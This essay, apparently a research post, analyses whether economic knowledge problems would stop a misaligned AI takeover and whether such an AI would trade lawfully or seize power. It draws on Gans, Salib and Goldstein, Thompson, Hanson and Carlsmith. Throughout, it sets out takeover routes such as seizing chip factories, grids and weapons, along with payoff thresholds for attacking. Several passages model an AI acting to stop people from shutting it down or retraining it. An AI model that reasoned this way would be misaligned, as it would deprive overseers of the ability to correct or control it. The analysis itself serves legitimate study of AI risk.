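Parson considers three versions. "Quantity Max" acts like a Soviet planner and tells each firm what it will receive and what it must produce. Even if the deliveries match up perfectly, managers can cut quality, skim off materials or mistreat workers wherever Max can't see. Parson argues that this problem hampered past planning systems and would persist no matter how powerful the computer was.

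"Price Max" sets prices instead, much as Lange's planning board would have, and lets firms keep enough of their profits to motivate the managers. This reduces the temptation to cheat. But to set the right prices, Max needs the information that buyers and sellers reveal by trading, or a good substitute. Max could get this information by letting them trade and watching the prices they agree on.

"Pigovian Max" leaves market prices in place and adds a tax or subsidy to each sale to account for effects on other people, such as pollution. (The name comes from Arthur Pigou, the economist associated with such taxes.) Parson finds this version the most promising. Some of Parson's reasons concern people's liberty, which a misaligned AI might not care about. But the need for data and for managers who do their jobs well would affect any planner that depended on people.

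Robson and Tosi's *AI and Political Economy* quotes the economist Daron Acemoglu, who imagined planners with vastly more computing power and asked, "Would Hayek then be happy with central planning?" Hayek probably wouldn't, because a faster computer helps with the logic of the problem but not with collecting the facts.

### If the carpenter, the shopkeeper and the planner were one AI

All of this assumes the planner has to learn from someone else. But software is easy to copy, so an AI might replace the carpenter and the shopkeeper with copies of itself. The commenter on Forethought's newsletter grants that within a single unified system, or among agents whose goals are perfectly aligned, eliciting information is just a matter of communication. The carpenter copy would tell the planner copy how many tables it could make, and neither would gain by lying.

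The copies would need to share a goal as well as abilities, though. If two copies were each told to maximise their own shop's profits, they would be competitors, and each would have a reason to mislead a planner about its costs. Rival businesses that use the same AI model today are in much the same position. Parson considers a similar case in which separate AIs run the firms and may want to enrich them. Max would then be bargaining with other AIs instead of people, but they could still hide things from it.

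Marginal Revolution's *AIs and Spontaneous Order* predicts an economy with millions of AI agents buying and selling. Any AI that tried to plan such an economy would have to anticipate all the others, which would get harder as they became more capable. More computing power would therefore make the planner more capable but also make the economy more complex. This is a good argument if the agents are rivals and none is far ahead of the rest, but it is much weaker if the agents are copies with a common goal, because they would have no reason to outwit one another.

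These copies still wouldn't all know the same things. A copy working as a carpenter would see a crack in a plank before the planner did. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that an economy run entirely by AI would still leave some decisions to local systems, because signals take time to travel and links can fail. A rover on Mars, for example, can't wait for instructions from Earth every time it reaches a rock. This is a reason to delegate decisions, as armies and firms do, but delegating them doesn't require a market.

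The copies would also need a way to decide whether steel should go to a railway or a ship. Marian Tupy and Peter Boettke, whom Marginal Revolution quotes, argue that prices come only from real bidding over scarce resources, and copies with a single goal wouldn't bid against one another in earnest. But the copies could use shadow prices, valuing each tonne of steel by how much it would advance their goal. A large group of copies might then resemble the household that Mises thought could do without market prices.

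Copies of the AI would be worse at discovering new things because, reasoning alike, they would tend to reject the same good ideas, with no one like Sony's Morita to back an idea that the others rejected. The AI could assign some copies to try ideas that the others thought hopeless, but it would still choose which of those ideas to try. Nobody knows how much this would hold the AI back, and it might matter little if the AI wanted more of something it already knew how to make.

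The copies also couldn't replace customers if the AI were trying to give people what they want. An AI with its own goal could ignore customers, but it would still depend on miners, engineers and lorry drivers until its copies could do their work too.

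## Whether the knowledge problem would stop a takeover

Someone might conclude from Hayek's argument that an AI takeover is impossible. Written out, the inference would be:

1. No single mind can use a whole economy's resources well.
2. Taking control of a society requires using its resources well.
3. Therefore, no single mind can take control of a society.

Even if no mind, however capable, could use a whole economy's resources well, this would prevent a takeover only if control required using them well. Neither Mises nor Hayek defended that premise. Mises expected a planned economy to be wasteful but to keep running. Hayek feared that central planning would lead to dictatorship, which suggests he thought bad planners could hold on to power.

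Some ways of taking control hardly involve running an economy. An AI that only wanted to stop people from switching it off could disable their armies and leave them to feed themselves. Even an AI that did need an economy would only have to be stronger than whoever resisted it, and it might succeed while wasting most of its resources.

### Russia under War Communism

Between 1918 and 1921, the Bolsheviks tried something close to what Mises said couldn't work. They nationalised industry without compensation, took grain from peasants and banned private trade. Their 1919 platform promised to prepare to abolish money, as the blogger guive recounts in *The case for AI property rights*. Lenin later named these policies War Communism.

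In *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery*, Markevich and Harrison (2011) estimated how production changed on the territory that became the Soviet Union. The table's output columns show each year's production as a percentage of the 1913 level.

| Year | National income | Large-scale industry | Agriculture | Military services as % of that year's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1917 | 82.1 | 73.3 | 80.1 | 8.9 |
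| 1918 | 50.1 | 31.4 | 61.2 | 0.8 |
| 1919 | 42.7 | 16.6 | 53.2 | 5.3 |
| 1920 | 42.0 | 17.5 | 50.1 | 10.5 |
| 1921 | 38.2 | 15.9 | 45.0 | 8.5 |
| 1922 | 44.1 | 22.1 | 53.9 | 3.8 |
| 1926/27 | 102.1 | 101.4 | 106.4 | 0.6 |

In the spring of 1919, the average worker in Petrograd ate fewer than 1,600 calories a day, less than half the figure four years later. From 1914 to 1923, about 13 million more people died than would have died in peacetime, only one in eight on the battlefields of the First World War. The Bolsheviks still won the civil war, and their party governed for another seventy years.

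Markevich and Harrison attribute the fall in output more to confiscation and rule by decree than to the fighting. Output fell fastest before the heaviest fighting between the Red and White armies, and it fell most in the industries that the state took over. Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence has flaws. The records for 1918 are the worst of any year, and the Bolsheviks' enemies held much of the territory for part of the period. By Markevich and Harrison's figures, more than a fifth of the fall in national income between 1917 and 1918 came from the old army going home.

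The cause of the economic collapse hardly matters to the question of control, though, because the government stayed in power. It put a growing share of a shrinking economy into the Red Army, which fought largely with weapons left over from the war against Germany.

It also helped the Bolsheviks that their enemies were fighting in the same ruined country. Markevich and Harrison compare Russia with the Confederacy in the American Civil War, where production also fell by about half. The Confederacy lost to an opponent whose economy was still working. An AI might lose in the same way if it ruined the part of the world it had seized while the rest went on making weapons and chips.

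### The return of trade

The Soviet government extended War Communism during 1920, even after defeating the last of the Whites, according to the historian Siegelbaum in *Lenin Introduces NEP*. Lenin changed course in March 1921. His New Economic Policy replaced grain seizures with a tax and let peasants and small businesses trade again. In a speech quoted in *50 Years Ago*, he admitted that "we made a blunder" in deciding to move immediately to communist production and distribution.

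By then the collapse threatened the government. Prices were soaring, famine was spreading, and sailors at the Kronstadt naval base rebelled that same month. Running an economy badly can eventually threaten a ruler's hold on power, but the ruler can respond by letting people trade and taxing them, as Lenin did. Recovery began in 1922, and national income passed its 1913 level within five years, though income per head was still slightly below its own 1913 level in 1928.

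An AI could tax a working economy from the start instead of first trying to run it by command. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) expects a patient AI with no rivals to do roughly this, acting as a "rational autocrat" with a stake in what people produce.

But when shortages returned in the late 1920s, Stalin used force instead of markets. Between 1930 and 1932, consumption per head fell by 14% while national income per head rose by 1%, and about six million people died in the famine of the early 1930s. Markevich and Harrison point out that the state could still keep soldiers and industrial workers alive by taking food from peasants and forced labourers, who died. A ruler that doesn't care about its subjects can get enough of what it wants from an economy even when that economy serves them terribly.

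### When the AI still needs people

The Bolsheviks did worst where they depended on millions of scattered people. From 1919 to 1920, with command fully in place, large-scale industry grew by 5.5%, although from a tiny base, while agriculture shrank by 5.8%. Peasants had no reason to grow more than they needed, because the state would take the rest. They also played what Markevich and Harrison call a "deadly game" with the authorities over how much grain the villages had. Armed officials could search a barn, but they couldn't get an honest answer about the harvest or seize grain that nobody had planted.

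An AI that seized the world's chip factories and power grids would face similar problems with engineers and suppliers. It might also have less to fall back on than Russia did, because most Russians were peasants who could still grow food when the factories stopped. A chip factory that receives 16% of its usual supplies may make no chips at all if one essential chemical is missing.

On the other hand, the AI would be taking over a chip industry that already exists. Klein (1996), in *Economic Calculation and the Limits of Organization*, quotes the economist Richard Ericson's observation that the Soviet system was particularly effective at catching up, because planners could copy a working model. They could also push a few priorities through regardless of the harm to other sectors, though they couldn't know whether the results were worth it. An AI that had just seized a factory would also have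 a working model to copy, and it might have only a few priorities. It would struggle with everything that changes, such as machines that break in new ways and suppliers who stop delivering.

How much this protects people depends on how long the AI could run on what it had and how long it would need to build machines that could replace human workers. Suppose its spare parts for the power grid would last two years. If it needed four years to build machines that could make more, it would have to win people's cooperation or lose its electricity. If it needed only one year, people couldn't stop it by refusing to work. Bad planning would slow the building, so the knowledge problem could decide a close case. But it would protect people only while the AI needed their work, and an AI that understood this could put off seizing anything until it no longer needed them.

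### An AI that can't trust its helpers

If Hayek was right that the person on the spot has to make many decisions, an AI would have to delegate. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) argues that delegation could be so dangerous for an AI that it would choose not to seek power.

Gans starts from a "jungle" economy, a model by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. People's strength, s, runs from 0 to 1, and a person of strength s owns resources f(s). An AI that wants only to make paperclips arrives with no strength at all. It can buy strength at a total cost of c(s), and it can then rob everyone below it. If

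f(s) > c′(s)

at every level, each extra bit of strength brings in more than it costs. The AI robs the weakest people first, spends some of the proceeds on becoming stronger, and continues until it is stronger than everyone and owns everything.

Gans then adds two assumptions. An AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specific goals of their own, and only an AI that specialises in gaining power can gain it. The paperclip AI would then have the same problem with this specialist that people had with the paperclip AI. The specialist would become stronger and take everyone's resources for its own purposes, including the paperclip AI's. That would leave no paperclips, so the paperclip AI never switches it on. It would switch on an AI that specialises in research, because that AI would have no power of its own and the paperclip AI could cut off its resources. Gans concludes that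 the paperclip AI would gain resources only through voluntary trade, so its existence couldn't make people worse off.

Gans argues that the specialist would be a threat even if the paperclip AI gave it the goal of collecting resources and handing them over, because the specialist could never be certain that it had finished. It would keep some resources and go on gathering power in case it needed more, and the paperclip AI would be too weak to stop it.

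The assumption that an AI can improve only through separate AIs is harder to defend. Gans acknowledges that the danger would return if an AI could become more powerful and still commit itself to its original goal, and says the paper can't settle whether this is possible. An AI might also hand the job to an exact copy of itself. A copy with the same goal wouldn't create the conflict of interest that Gans's argument needs, at least until further training changed it. Thompson takes up the harder case, in which the AI is strong enough to control any AI it delegates to.

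Gans's story also begins with people switching on an AI that they can't control. If people can make that mistake, or knowingly take that risk, an AI might too. In the model, the paperclip AI is certain to lose everything, but a real AI that saw a 10% chance of betrayal might think the gamble worthwhile. Even an AI that only traded could leave some people worse off. If it bought enormous amounts of electricity, for example, it would raise the bills of people who had never dealt with it.

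### One owner of everything

An AI that avoided force could still try to buy the whole economy. Rothbard claimed that a single private owner would face the same problem as a planning board, and he supported this with a small example. The example appears in the Mises Institute's *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market*, an edition of his 1962 treatise.

The Jones Company buys materials for 100 ounces of gold and spends a year turning them into a half-finished product. It then spends another 15 ounces on labour and land, and a year later sells the finished product for 140. The company is making money, but it needs to know which stage is profitable. If other firms trade the half-finished product at 103 ounces, Jones can calculate the return on each stage. The first stage turned 100 ounces into 103, a return of 3%, which is less than the 5% Jones could have earned in interest. The second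 stage turned 118 ounces (103 plus 15) into 140, a return of about 19%. (Rothbard's text has 29%, which seems to be a slip.) Jones should probably close the first plant and buy the half-finished product from another firm.

If no other firm made the half-finished product, Jones would have no price for it and couldn't tell the good plant from the bad one. Rothbard thought this limits how large a firm can grow. A firm that absorbed one market after another would create "islands of noncalculable chaos", and if one owner held everything, the chaos would be complete. In his view, Mises's argument applies to any sole owner, not specifically to a socialist state, and so includes an owner that acquired everything through voluntary purchases.

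Klein develops this into a theory of how large an organisation can get, and separates it from the problem of motivating people. Even if everyone worked as hard as the head of the firm wanted, the head would still have to know what to tell them to do. Similarly, an AI staffed by loyal copies of itself would still have to work out which plant to close.

But Rothbard overstated the point. Carmakers cast engine blocks that nobody else makes or buys, and they don't descend into chaos. Klein says that firms without an outside price usually add a margin to the cost of making a part, or let the divisions that make and use it bargain over the price. Klein considers these methods costly and inefficient, and thinks a firm that was the only maker and only user of a capital good wouldn't be viable. But Klein also notes that there was little empirical work on how much these methods hurt firms. It is safer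 to conclude that a single owner would make worse decisions, not that it would be unable to make any.

The knowledge problem also might not stop an AI from buying too much. Rothbard thought that losses would stop a private firm long before it owned everything, but wouldn't stop a state, whose officials don't fear losses. An AI that wanted security more than profit would be more like the state. It might buy the last independent steelmaker so that nobody else could build weapons, and accept the waste.

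An AI that did care about waste could own nearly all of every industry and leave a few independent firms in business to preserve market prices. Klein notes that, on Rothbard's view, a firm needs only one other producer in a market to get a usable price. If the AI were the buyer or seller in almost every deal, prices would mostly reflect its own bids and so would be less informative. But it would still own far more than it needed to control society.

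Prices in other countries would also help an AI plan. Mises thought that Soviet planners could draw up plans only because they had foreign prices to look up. *The Forgotten Contribution* (2004) quotes Rothbard's view that one socialist country can "vaguely approximate" rational prices in this way, while a socialist world state couldn't. An AI that controlled one country would therefore find planning easier than one that controlled every country.

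### Could copies trade with one another?

An AI that owned everything might try to recreate the missing prices by giving its copies separate budgets and letting them trade. Mises rejected a similar idea for socialist states. Klein explains that Mises's main doubt was about investors, because a state can't ask people to "play speculation and investment", though its managers might well imitate those of private firms. Investors decide which industries should grow and which should close, and Mises thought people would do this properly only with their own property at stake.

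Copies with a common goal may not need the fear of poverty to make them careful. Each could bid what it thought steel was worth to that goal, and the AI could increase the budgets of copies whose forecasts were consistently better. *Economic Calculation and the Organization of Markets* argues that without transaction costs there would be no calculation problem. Copies that negotiate in milliseconds and don't lie to one another would still have some transaction costs, but probably much lower ones than human firms have.

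Klein would disagree, because he thinks no artificial market can reproduce the bidding of real entrepreneurs, who keep trying new products and methods. His objection is fair if the traders are copies that all think alike. The AI could get more varied judgments, and so better prices, by creating traders with different goals and letting them keep what they earned. But it would have to give up some control, because a trader that grew rich might stop taking orders, which is Gans's problem again.

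How much a misaligned AI would be willing to trade depends on its goal. An AI that needed a stream of new inventions would lose more by doing without independent rivals than one that only wanted more chips like today's.

### What form a takeover would probably take

While an AI still depended on people, it would do better to control a few important things than to direct everything. It might hold the power stations, chip factories and weapons, and leave farms, shops and most suppliers to their owners. This would be true whether it had bought what it held or seized it. The knowledge problem is therefore mostly a reason to run the economy through markets after gaining control, not a reason to gain control by buying rather than by force.

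If an AI did try to command everything at once, Russia's experience suggests that output would fall quickly, and perhaps most in the industries the AI had seized. Half of the fall in Russia's large-scale industrial output between 1913 and 1921 came in 1918. A fall like that could weaken the AI while people elsewhere still had the means to resist. If nobody resisted, the AI could bring back trade, as Lenin did, or accept the lower output.

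Guive draws a more hopeful lesson from War Communism, that AIs would leave people's property alone because confiscation would ruin the economy the AIs depend on. But Guive accepts that this reasoning wouldn't apply to a single AI that had far surpassed everyone else, because it wouldn't need to preserve the existing economy.

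## The case that a misaligned AI would trade and keep to the law

A misaligned AI might do better by avoiding a fight, even one it could win. Several economists, legal scholars and philosophers argue that such an AI would have good reason to work, trade and invest like anyone else, and to obey the law while doing so. They conclude that even an AI that didn't care about people would often gain more from trade than from theft or war.

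### Robots as neighbours

The economist Robin Hanson once asked his law and economics students what kind of robots they would want in the future. Most wanted weak robots, stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. The experts he met at an AI workshop were happy with powerful robots, but thought it very important that they have the right values. Hanson disagreed with both groups in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009).

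If you had to leave your country and choose another, you would want one where people valued your skills, sold you good things cheaply and kept theft and violence in check. You probably wouldn't look for one full of sickly, stupid people, or study how its citizens answer surveys about their values. Hanson thought we should want the same from robots, and that if they get what they want mainly through voluntary exchange, we shouldn't much care what they want. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he wrote that people already use trade, contracts, law and treaties to live with others who look and act differently. The others only have to be similar enough to use these methods too.

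For a future in which robots far surpass people, Hanson switched to the comparison of choosing a country to retire in. People would have few skills to sell and would live on what they owned, so they would depend on the robots to respect their property. Hanson thought the robots could keep doing so if they used the same law to keep the peace among themselves.

Some of Hanson's readers expected the robots to exterminate people instead. He replied the next day in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* by asking why we don't kill retirees and take their savings. Such an attack would be hard to organise, and it would make the next one easier, so everyone who joined in would have to wonder which group would be next. Retirees also live among the rest of us, so they would hear about the plan early and could retaliate or suggest a different victim. Hanson therefore wanted robots to live and trade among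 people too. In a 1994 essay, he had already warned against treating uploads, or computer copies of human minds, as property.

The comparison with retirees makes the argument look stronger than it is. Most workers expect to retire, so they have a personal interest in protecting retirees' savings, but no AI expects to become human. Hanson also observed in his 1994 essay that violence is more common between groups that live apart, and AIs might come to deal mostly with one another.

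The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that lawful wealth would serve almost any goal an AI might have, and that earning it would be less risky for the AI than going to war. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives an example in which a war between people and AIs would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side would then get 40% of the original resources on average, so both would do better under any peaceful division that gave each of them more than that.

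People might not like the terms, though. If the AIs had a 90% chance of winning a war, they could expect 72% from it and people 8%. Both sides could still do better with a peaceful division, but only if the AIs got more than 72%. AIs that could earn only 10% by lawful work would do better to fight, or threaten to, unless they had little use for more.

### Why the other states don't rob Alaska

Guive argues that a theft makes everyone wonder who will be next. Alaska's wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take away Alaskans' rights, and they would easily win a civil war. Part of the reason they don't is that they care about Alaskans, but Guive thinks the biggest reason is that it would destroy trust in property everywhere. People in Montana, for example, would start to worry about their own land and might stop investing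 in it.

AIs that owned property would be in a similar position. If some of them robbed people, each would have to worry that the others might rob it next, so they would have a reason to leave human property alone even if people had become useless to them as workers. An AI that owned nothing wouldn't have this worry, which is one reason Guive wants the law to give AIs property rights. Another is that AIs with their own wages could choose whether to repay their training costs, so companies would have a commercial reason to train AIs that wanted to repay them.

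The argument fails if the AIs can settle on a different rule that protects them and leaves people out. Guive describes three such rules:

- A single superintelligent AI owns everything, and has no other AIs to reassure.
- Only those with a superhuman ability to make and keep agreements have property rights.
- Only AIs have property rights, simply because they are AIs.

Guive thinks a single superintelligence is unlikely, because it would probably have to come from AI rapidly improving its own software while the supply of chips stayed the same. Guive puts the chance of this at 5–10%, since recent progress has depended on more chips and more data. If AI improves more gradually, many different AIs will work alongside people for a while and get used to the same property law.

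Even perfectly rational AIs might struggle to reach agreements, because it could be hard to prove how strong they were without giving away an advantage, or to guarantee that they would keep a promise. They could jointly build another AI to enforce a deal, but one of them might hide a back door in it. Guive also sees no reason why the main division should be between AIs and humans rather than between mixed alliances of both.

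The historical evidence for this argument is mixed. Guive notes that the British didn't confiscate all property in India, and that some royal houses kept their lands until 1948. But the United States took the Cherokees' land despite its treaties with them. Guive argues that this hurt Americans too, because other tribes then had less reason to trust American offers, which made the wars with them worse. Yet settlers still wanted to own farms, because they could see that the government was taking land from Native Americans and not from people like them. AIs might be just as confident that taking property from humans wouldn't lead to taking it from AIs.

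### A game that contracts could change

Salib, a legal scholar, and Goldstein, a philosopher, start from current law, which treats an AI as its owner's property. Suppose a company has an AI whose goals overlap 40% with the company's, and could replace it with one whose goals overlap 80%. The company has a strong incentive to switch off or retrain the old AI. An AI that can plan ahead will foresee this and have an incentive to stop the company and anyone who would help the company.

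Salib and Goldstein model the relationship between people and a misaligned AI as a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. People can attack by, for example, shutting the AI down or retraining it. The AI attacks by permanently disempowering people so that they can't strike back.

| | People leave the AI alone | People attack |
|---|---|---|
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 3,000, people 3,000 | AI 0, people 5,000 |
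| **AI attacks** | AI 5,000, people 0 | AI 1,000, people 1,000 |

If people leave the AI alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. If they attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing otherwise. Attacking is therefore better for each side whatever the other does. Both attack and get 1,000 each, though they could have had 3,000 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

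Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't deter it from attacking, because it already expects people to shut it down. The two sides couldn't rely on a contract not to attack each other either, since a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it.

People could promise never to delete the AI but still make it work for them. In the model, this could give the AI 1,500 and people 3,500. The AI would obey because fighting would get it only 1,000, and people would prefer this to the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But this solution is fragile. If attacking an opponent that didn't fight back were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would be only 3,999 to share. No split would work, because the AI would need more than 1,000 and people more than 3,000. The AI might also doubt that people would keep a promise that cost them money.

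Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them, much as corporations can. An AI could then, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing time. Each side would get something it valued more than what it gave up, and a court could enforce such a small deal. In the model, an exchange is worth 3 to each side, far less than the 5,000 it could get by attacking. But an attack ends the game, whereas the two sides can keep trading, and after 1,667 exchanges each has 5,001.

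This calculation treats a gain in the distant future as equal to one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting future gains would generally just mean more exchanges were needed, but with enough discounting, no number would be enough. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance before each new exchange that trading will end for good, perhaps because people change the law. The AI can then expect about 1,000 exchanges, worth 3,000 in total, so it should attack. If each exchange were worth 10, the total would be about 10,000, so it should trade. The result depends on how valuable the trade is and how secure the AI thinks its rights are.

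Even with these rights, each side would want to attack if it expected the other to. In the model, if long-run trade is worth 6,000 to the AI, it should cooperate only when it thinks people are at least 50% likely to do the same. If trade is worth 10,000, a 17% chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein think that giving AIs rights would also help by showing that people intend to cooperate.

Proponents of this view also cite evidence that trade makes people less likely to fight. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, researchers gave some Israelis the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks, and those Israelis became more likely to vote for peace. One review of research on trade and war found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. But none of these groups could copy themselves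 or expect to become vastly stronger than their trading partners within a few years.

### Could rights make an AI more dangerous?

An AI with these rights could also spend its earnings on weapons, political influence or making itself more capable. Salib and Goldstein reply that the rights make little difference to an AI that people can easily control, or to one so powerful that it has nothing to fear from them and nothing to gain by trading. They matter for AIs in between. In the model, these AIs would attack anyway if they had no rights, so granting rights can at worst delay the conflict. But the delay could be disastrous if it let an AI become unbeatable when people might have defeated it earlier.

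To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AIs to invest in weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight, and could require them to report how they use their computing power. AIs would have no general right to privacy or to copy themselves. Penalties would depend on how much closer a violation brought the AI to being uncontrollable, since the violation might not have harmed anyone yet.

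An AI with money and property would also have something to lose, so fines could deter it. People could make war more damaging to it, for example by preparing a system that would cripple advanced chip production in an emergency. These measures are sensible, but legal duties work only if people can tell when an AI breaks them.

### Buying zinc or stealing it

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, asks how much people could rely on punishment. In his example, an AI that doesn't care about people at all wants zinc to make paperclips, and it can buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals, people can accept the loss, or take the zinc back and punish the AI, for example by fining it or limiting its electricity.

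Thompson uses letters for the payoffs, but made-up numbers show how the game works. The AI gets 10 if it steals and escapes punishment, 6 if it trades, and −5 if people punish it. People lose 4 if they accept the theft. If they would lose only 2 by recovering the zinc and punishing the AI, they will do so. If they would lose 6, they are better off accepting the theft. The AI knows how they will respond, so it trades in the first case and steals in the second.

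An AI might therefore steal only small amounts, so that no single theft was worth punishing. People who expected more thefts would have a reason to punish the first one anyway, but this version of the game has only one round. It also assumes that people always notice a theft. If they might not, then with these numbers the AI does better on average by stealing than by trading when the chance of punishment is below about 27%.

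### AIs too strong to punish

Thompson then considers AIs that no government could punish. He starts with several equally strong AIs, each controlling its own area. People can't stop the local AI from taking their zinc, but they can move some of their production to an area whose AI takes less.

Suppose an AI that takes everything gets 10 in the first year, then 7 a year because some people have left. If it takes a smaller share, which Thompson calls skimming, people stay and it gets 8 every year. After three years, it has 24 either way, and after that it does better by skimming. In general, it will skim if

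δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

S is what the AI gets by taking everything in the first year (10), s is what it gets each year after that (7), and T is what it gets each year by skimming (8). The discount factor, δ, is how much the AI values next year's income compared with this year's. With these numbers, the AI skims if δ is at least two-thirds. This result depends on people having somewhere better to go, which the AIs could prevent by colluding.

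If there is only one AI, people can't leave. Thompson draws on the economist Mancur Olson's account of rulers, in which a bandit passing through takes everything, but one who stays to rule has an incentive to take less, because people who lose everything this year have little reason to produce much next year. The AI's choice then follows the same formula, except that output falls because people give up rather than move away. The AI might even commit to a fixed tax rate so that people feel safe producing more.

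Thompson expects such an AI to be patient, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. An AI that ruled alone might well be patient, but one that feared a newer model would soon replace it would have less reason to care about future supplies of materials such as zinc.

But neither of these AIs trades. Trade is worth 6 to them, and they can get more by taking zinc, even after people have moved away or given up. They take a share of what people make and give nothing in return. These two cases support the claim that a strong AI might leave people something, but not that it would keep to the law.

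Trade can occur even in Thompson's bleakest case, where the AI has only one chance to take anything and so has no stake in the future. If people expect it to steal whatever they make, they will make only enough zinc for themselves, leaving little to steal. The AI may then do better by paying in advance for zinc that people will make later. Thompson adapts this from the economist Peter Leeson's work on bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule. If delayed trade is worth 6 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 4, it will pay in advance as long as it values the delayed 6 at least as much as 4 now. Otherwise, it will ignore people, and they will live at subsistence level.

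Russian peasants did much the same under War Communism, and Lenin gave way, but Stalin later took their grain by force. An AI that could force people to work, or take the zinc and take back what it had paid, would have much less reason to pay them.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if people can't credibly threaten punishment, they have nowhere to go, and the AI is impatient. But this leaves out whether people produce enough to be worth keeping. The LessWrong post *Might law save us from uncaring AI* starts from the idea that, at first glance, a powerful AI would take people's property if the property was worth more, after the cost of stealing it, than anything people might produce with it for the AI. Thompson's AI can take zinc from the miners, but it can't replace them with robots. If robots could mine far more zinc, a patient AI would have more reason than an impatient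 one to take the mine, because it would care more about the extra zinc in later years.

### Would an AI still want human work?

People might keep finding paid work even if AIs became better at everything. Salib and Goldstein explain this with Alice, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour, and Betty, an accountant who would charge $300 to do Alice's taxes. Alice could do them herself in half an hour, twice as fast as Betty, but she would lose $500 of legal work, so she hires Betty. Betty has what economists call a comparative advantage, because she gives up less than Alice by doing the taxes, even though she is worse at it.

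An AI that wanted to find as many prime numbers as possible might hire people to maintain its servers. It could do the work better with robots, but controlling them would take computer chips that it could use to find primes. People don't need advanced chips to live, so hiring them would leave more chips for finding primes.

If the AI were short of energy rather than chips, the argument would fail, because people need energy too. An AI that could do the same work with less energy would have no reason to leave people any, and Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then want to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. They suggest that a more capable AI might solve its energy shortage, perhaps with fusion, but it could also build more chips, and then it would no longer need people's work to free up chips. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee that people could live on what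 they earned. An AI might pay a little for someone's work but gain more from using the land that grows that person's food.

Hanson and Guive's arguments don't depend on human labour staying valuable. They argue that people could live entirely on what they owned, because AIs would protect everyone's property in order to protect their own. But this works only if AIs don't fully trust one another. Salib and Goldstein's model treats all AIs as a single player, and they say that rights might stop keeping people safe if an AI could easily coordinate with many copies of itself. If the copies trusted one another completely, they wouldn't need human property law, and people would be safe only while their work was worth paying for or an attack would still cause the AIs significant losses.

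All these writers assume that a misaligned AI can plan ahead, responds to incentives, and has a goal that doesn't itself require harming people. Most also assume that it would want more from people than it could get in a single attack. That last assumption is more plausible for an AI that wants a steady supply of something than for one that mainly wants to make sure nobody can ever switch it off.

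These accounts differ on how people would fare. In Thompson's, the strongest AIs would tax people at will. Salib and Goldstein hope people could become immensely wealthy by working for AIs, and also more powerful, so that war would be too damaging for either side to risk. Hanson thought people's savings would buy them a "comfortable if not central place" in a world that robots had made. People might then live well under laws that the robots obeyed, even if the robots owned and ran nearly everything.

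## The case that it would trade only until it could seize control

If a misaligned AI obeys the law only because doing so serves its goals, it will stop when breaking the law would serve them better. While it is weak, people can punish it, and it needs their factories, electricity and labour. Each year of lawful trade could make it richer and harder to punish, while robots took over more of the work it used to pay people for. It might therefore trade honestly for decades and then take everything in a week, and people could not have used its record of honest trade to predict when.

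### What the AI would compare

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worked out what would have to be true for this to happen in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024). The AI has to be able to make plans and carry them out. It also has to care about results far enough ahead for a takeover to be useful, since an AI with five minutes to fetch a coffee gains nothing from a plan that takes a year. Finally, it has to prefer its best plan for taking over to the best thing it could do peacefully. Carlsmith breaks this last comparison into five factors:

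- how much the AI likes its best peaceful option
- how much it would value being in control
- how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get there, such as lying or killing
- how likely it thinks it is to succeed
- how much it would mind trying and failing

In a later essay, Carlsmith applies the same comparison to an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would then have to live abroad under another name. Whether she tries it depends on how much she wants the money, how much she likes her job, how she feels about stealing and how much she fears prison. Societies prevent crime partly by making it hard and partly by teaching children that it's wrong, and Carlsmith thinks people could use both approaches on AIs.

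Carlsmith argues that the classic case for expecting a takeover leaves out most of this comparison, because it assumes an AI that could take over very easily and in many different ways. Such an AI wouldn't have to worry about failing. If its training had made it unwilling to lie, it could choose a plan that involved no lying, or none that it recognised as lying. Even a slight preference for being in control would be enough to motivate a takeover. An AI that wanted a single paperclip might take over the world just to check that the paperclip existed. But if the attempt had a 1% chance of getting the AI shut down and the paperclip destroyed, leaving the world alone would look much better.

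An AI with only a few ways to take over is also easier to restrain. If it could take over only by deceiving people, even a crude aversion to deception might stop it. Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent AI could take over easily if AI improved extremely fast. Even then, takeover isn't certain, because people could have used the slightly weaker AIs that came before it to strengthen computer security and watch for trouble.

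### How likely success would have to be

The made-up payoffs used earlier for Thompson's zinc example also work for a takeover. Suppose success is worth 10 to the AI, failure −5 and continued trade 6. If p is the chance of success, trying to take over is better on average when

10p − 5(1 − p) > 6.

Attacking is better than trading when p, the chance of success, is above 11/15, or about 73%. At 60%, an attempt is worth 4 on average, so the AI should keep trading, but at 80% it is worth 7, so the AI should attack.

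The threshold falls if the AI doubts that people will let it keep trading. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026), people can trust an AI or shut it down first, in which case it gets nothing. If our AI sees a one-in-three chance of being shut down, trade is worth only 4 to it, and it should attack if its chance of success is above 60%. Threatening to shut down an AI that is behaving well could therefore make an attack more likely.

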